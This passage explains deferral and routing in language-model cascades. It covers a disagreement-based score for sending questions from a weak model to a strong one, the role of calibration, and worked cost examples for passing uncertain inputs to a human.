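Suppose the weak model answers 12, and the strong model answers 15 nine times in ten and 12 otherwise. The strong model's answer differs from the weak model's 90% of the time, and two answers sampled from the strong model differ from each other 18% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a score of 0.72, which favours deferring. If the strong model instead spreads its answers evenly over ten numbers, including 12, both rates are 90% and the score is 0. The weak answer is probably wrong in both cases, but the strong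 model is likely to correct it only in the first.

Small predictors learn the two disagreement rates from stored answers, so the strong model need not run before each decision. On benchmarks for mathematics, database queries and programming, this score beat a probe trained on correct labels at practical budgets. A separate comparison used heavy sampling to estimate the underlying probabilities. When at most 40% of questions could go to the strong model, the score worked better than even the weak model's exact chance of being right.

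The method depends on the strong model's answers being a good substitute for the truth. A strong model that confidently repeats the same wrong answer would receive deferrals it should not get, much as a dog specialist that is confident about teapots would mislead MaxProb. On a set of tool-use tasks where the strong model struggled, subtracting its self-disagreement made no significant difference.

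Calibration matters more in cascades that compare two models' confidence than in abstention, because recalibrating only one model's scores can change how questions rank by the difference between the two. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that, in cascades of Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, routing questions by calibrated confidence consistently worked better than routing them by uncalibrated confidence.

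A cascade can still abstain if neither model is reliable. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that passes doubtful questions to a large model, and then to a person if the large model is too uncertain. For some inputs, skipping the large model would be cheaper. Suppose calling that model costs 0.1 and asking a person, who is always right, costs 0.3. For input A, the expected cost is 0.5 with the first model's answer, 0.6 with the second's and 0.3 with the person's, so A should go straight to the person. For input B, the costs are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.3, so B should go to the second model.
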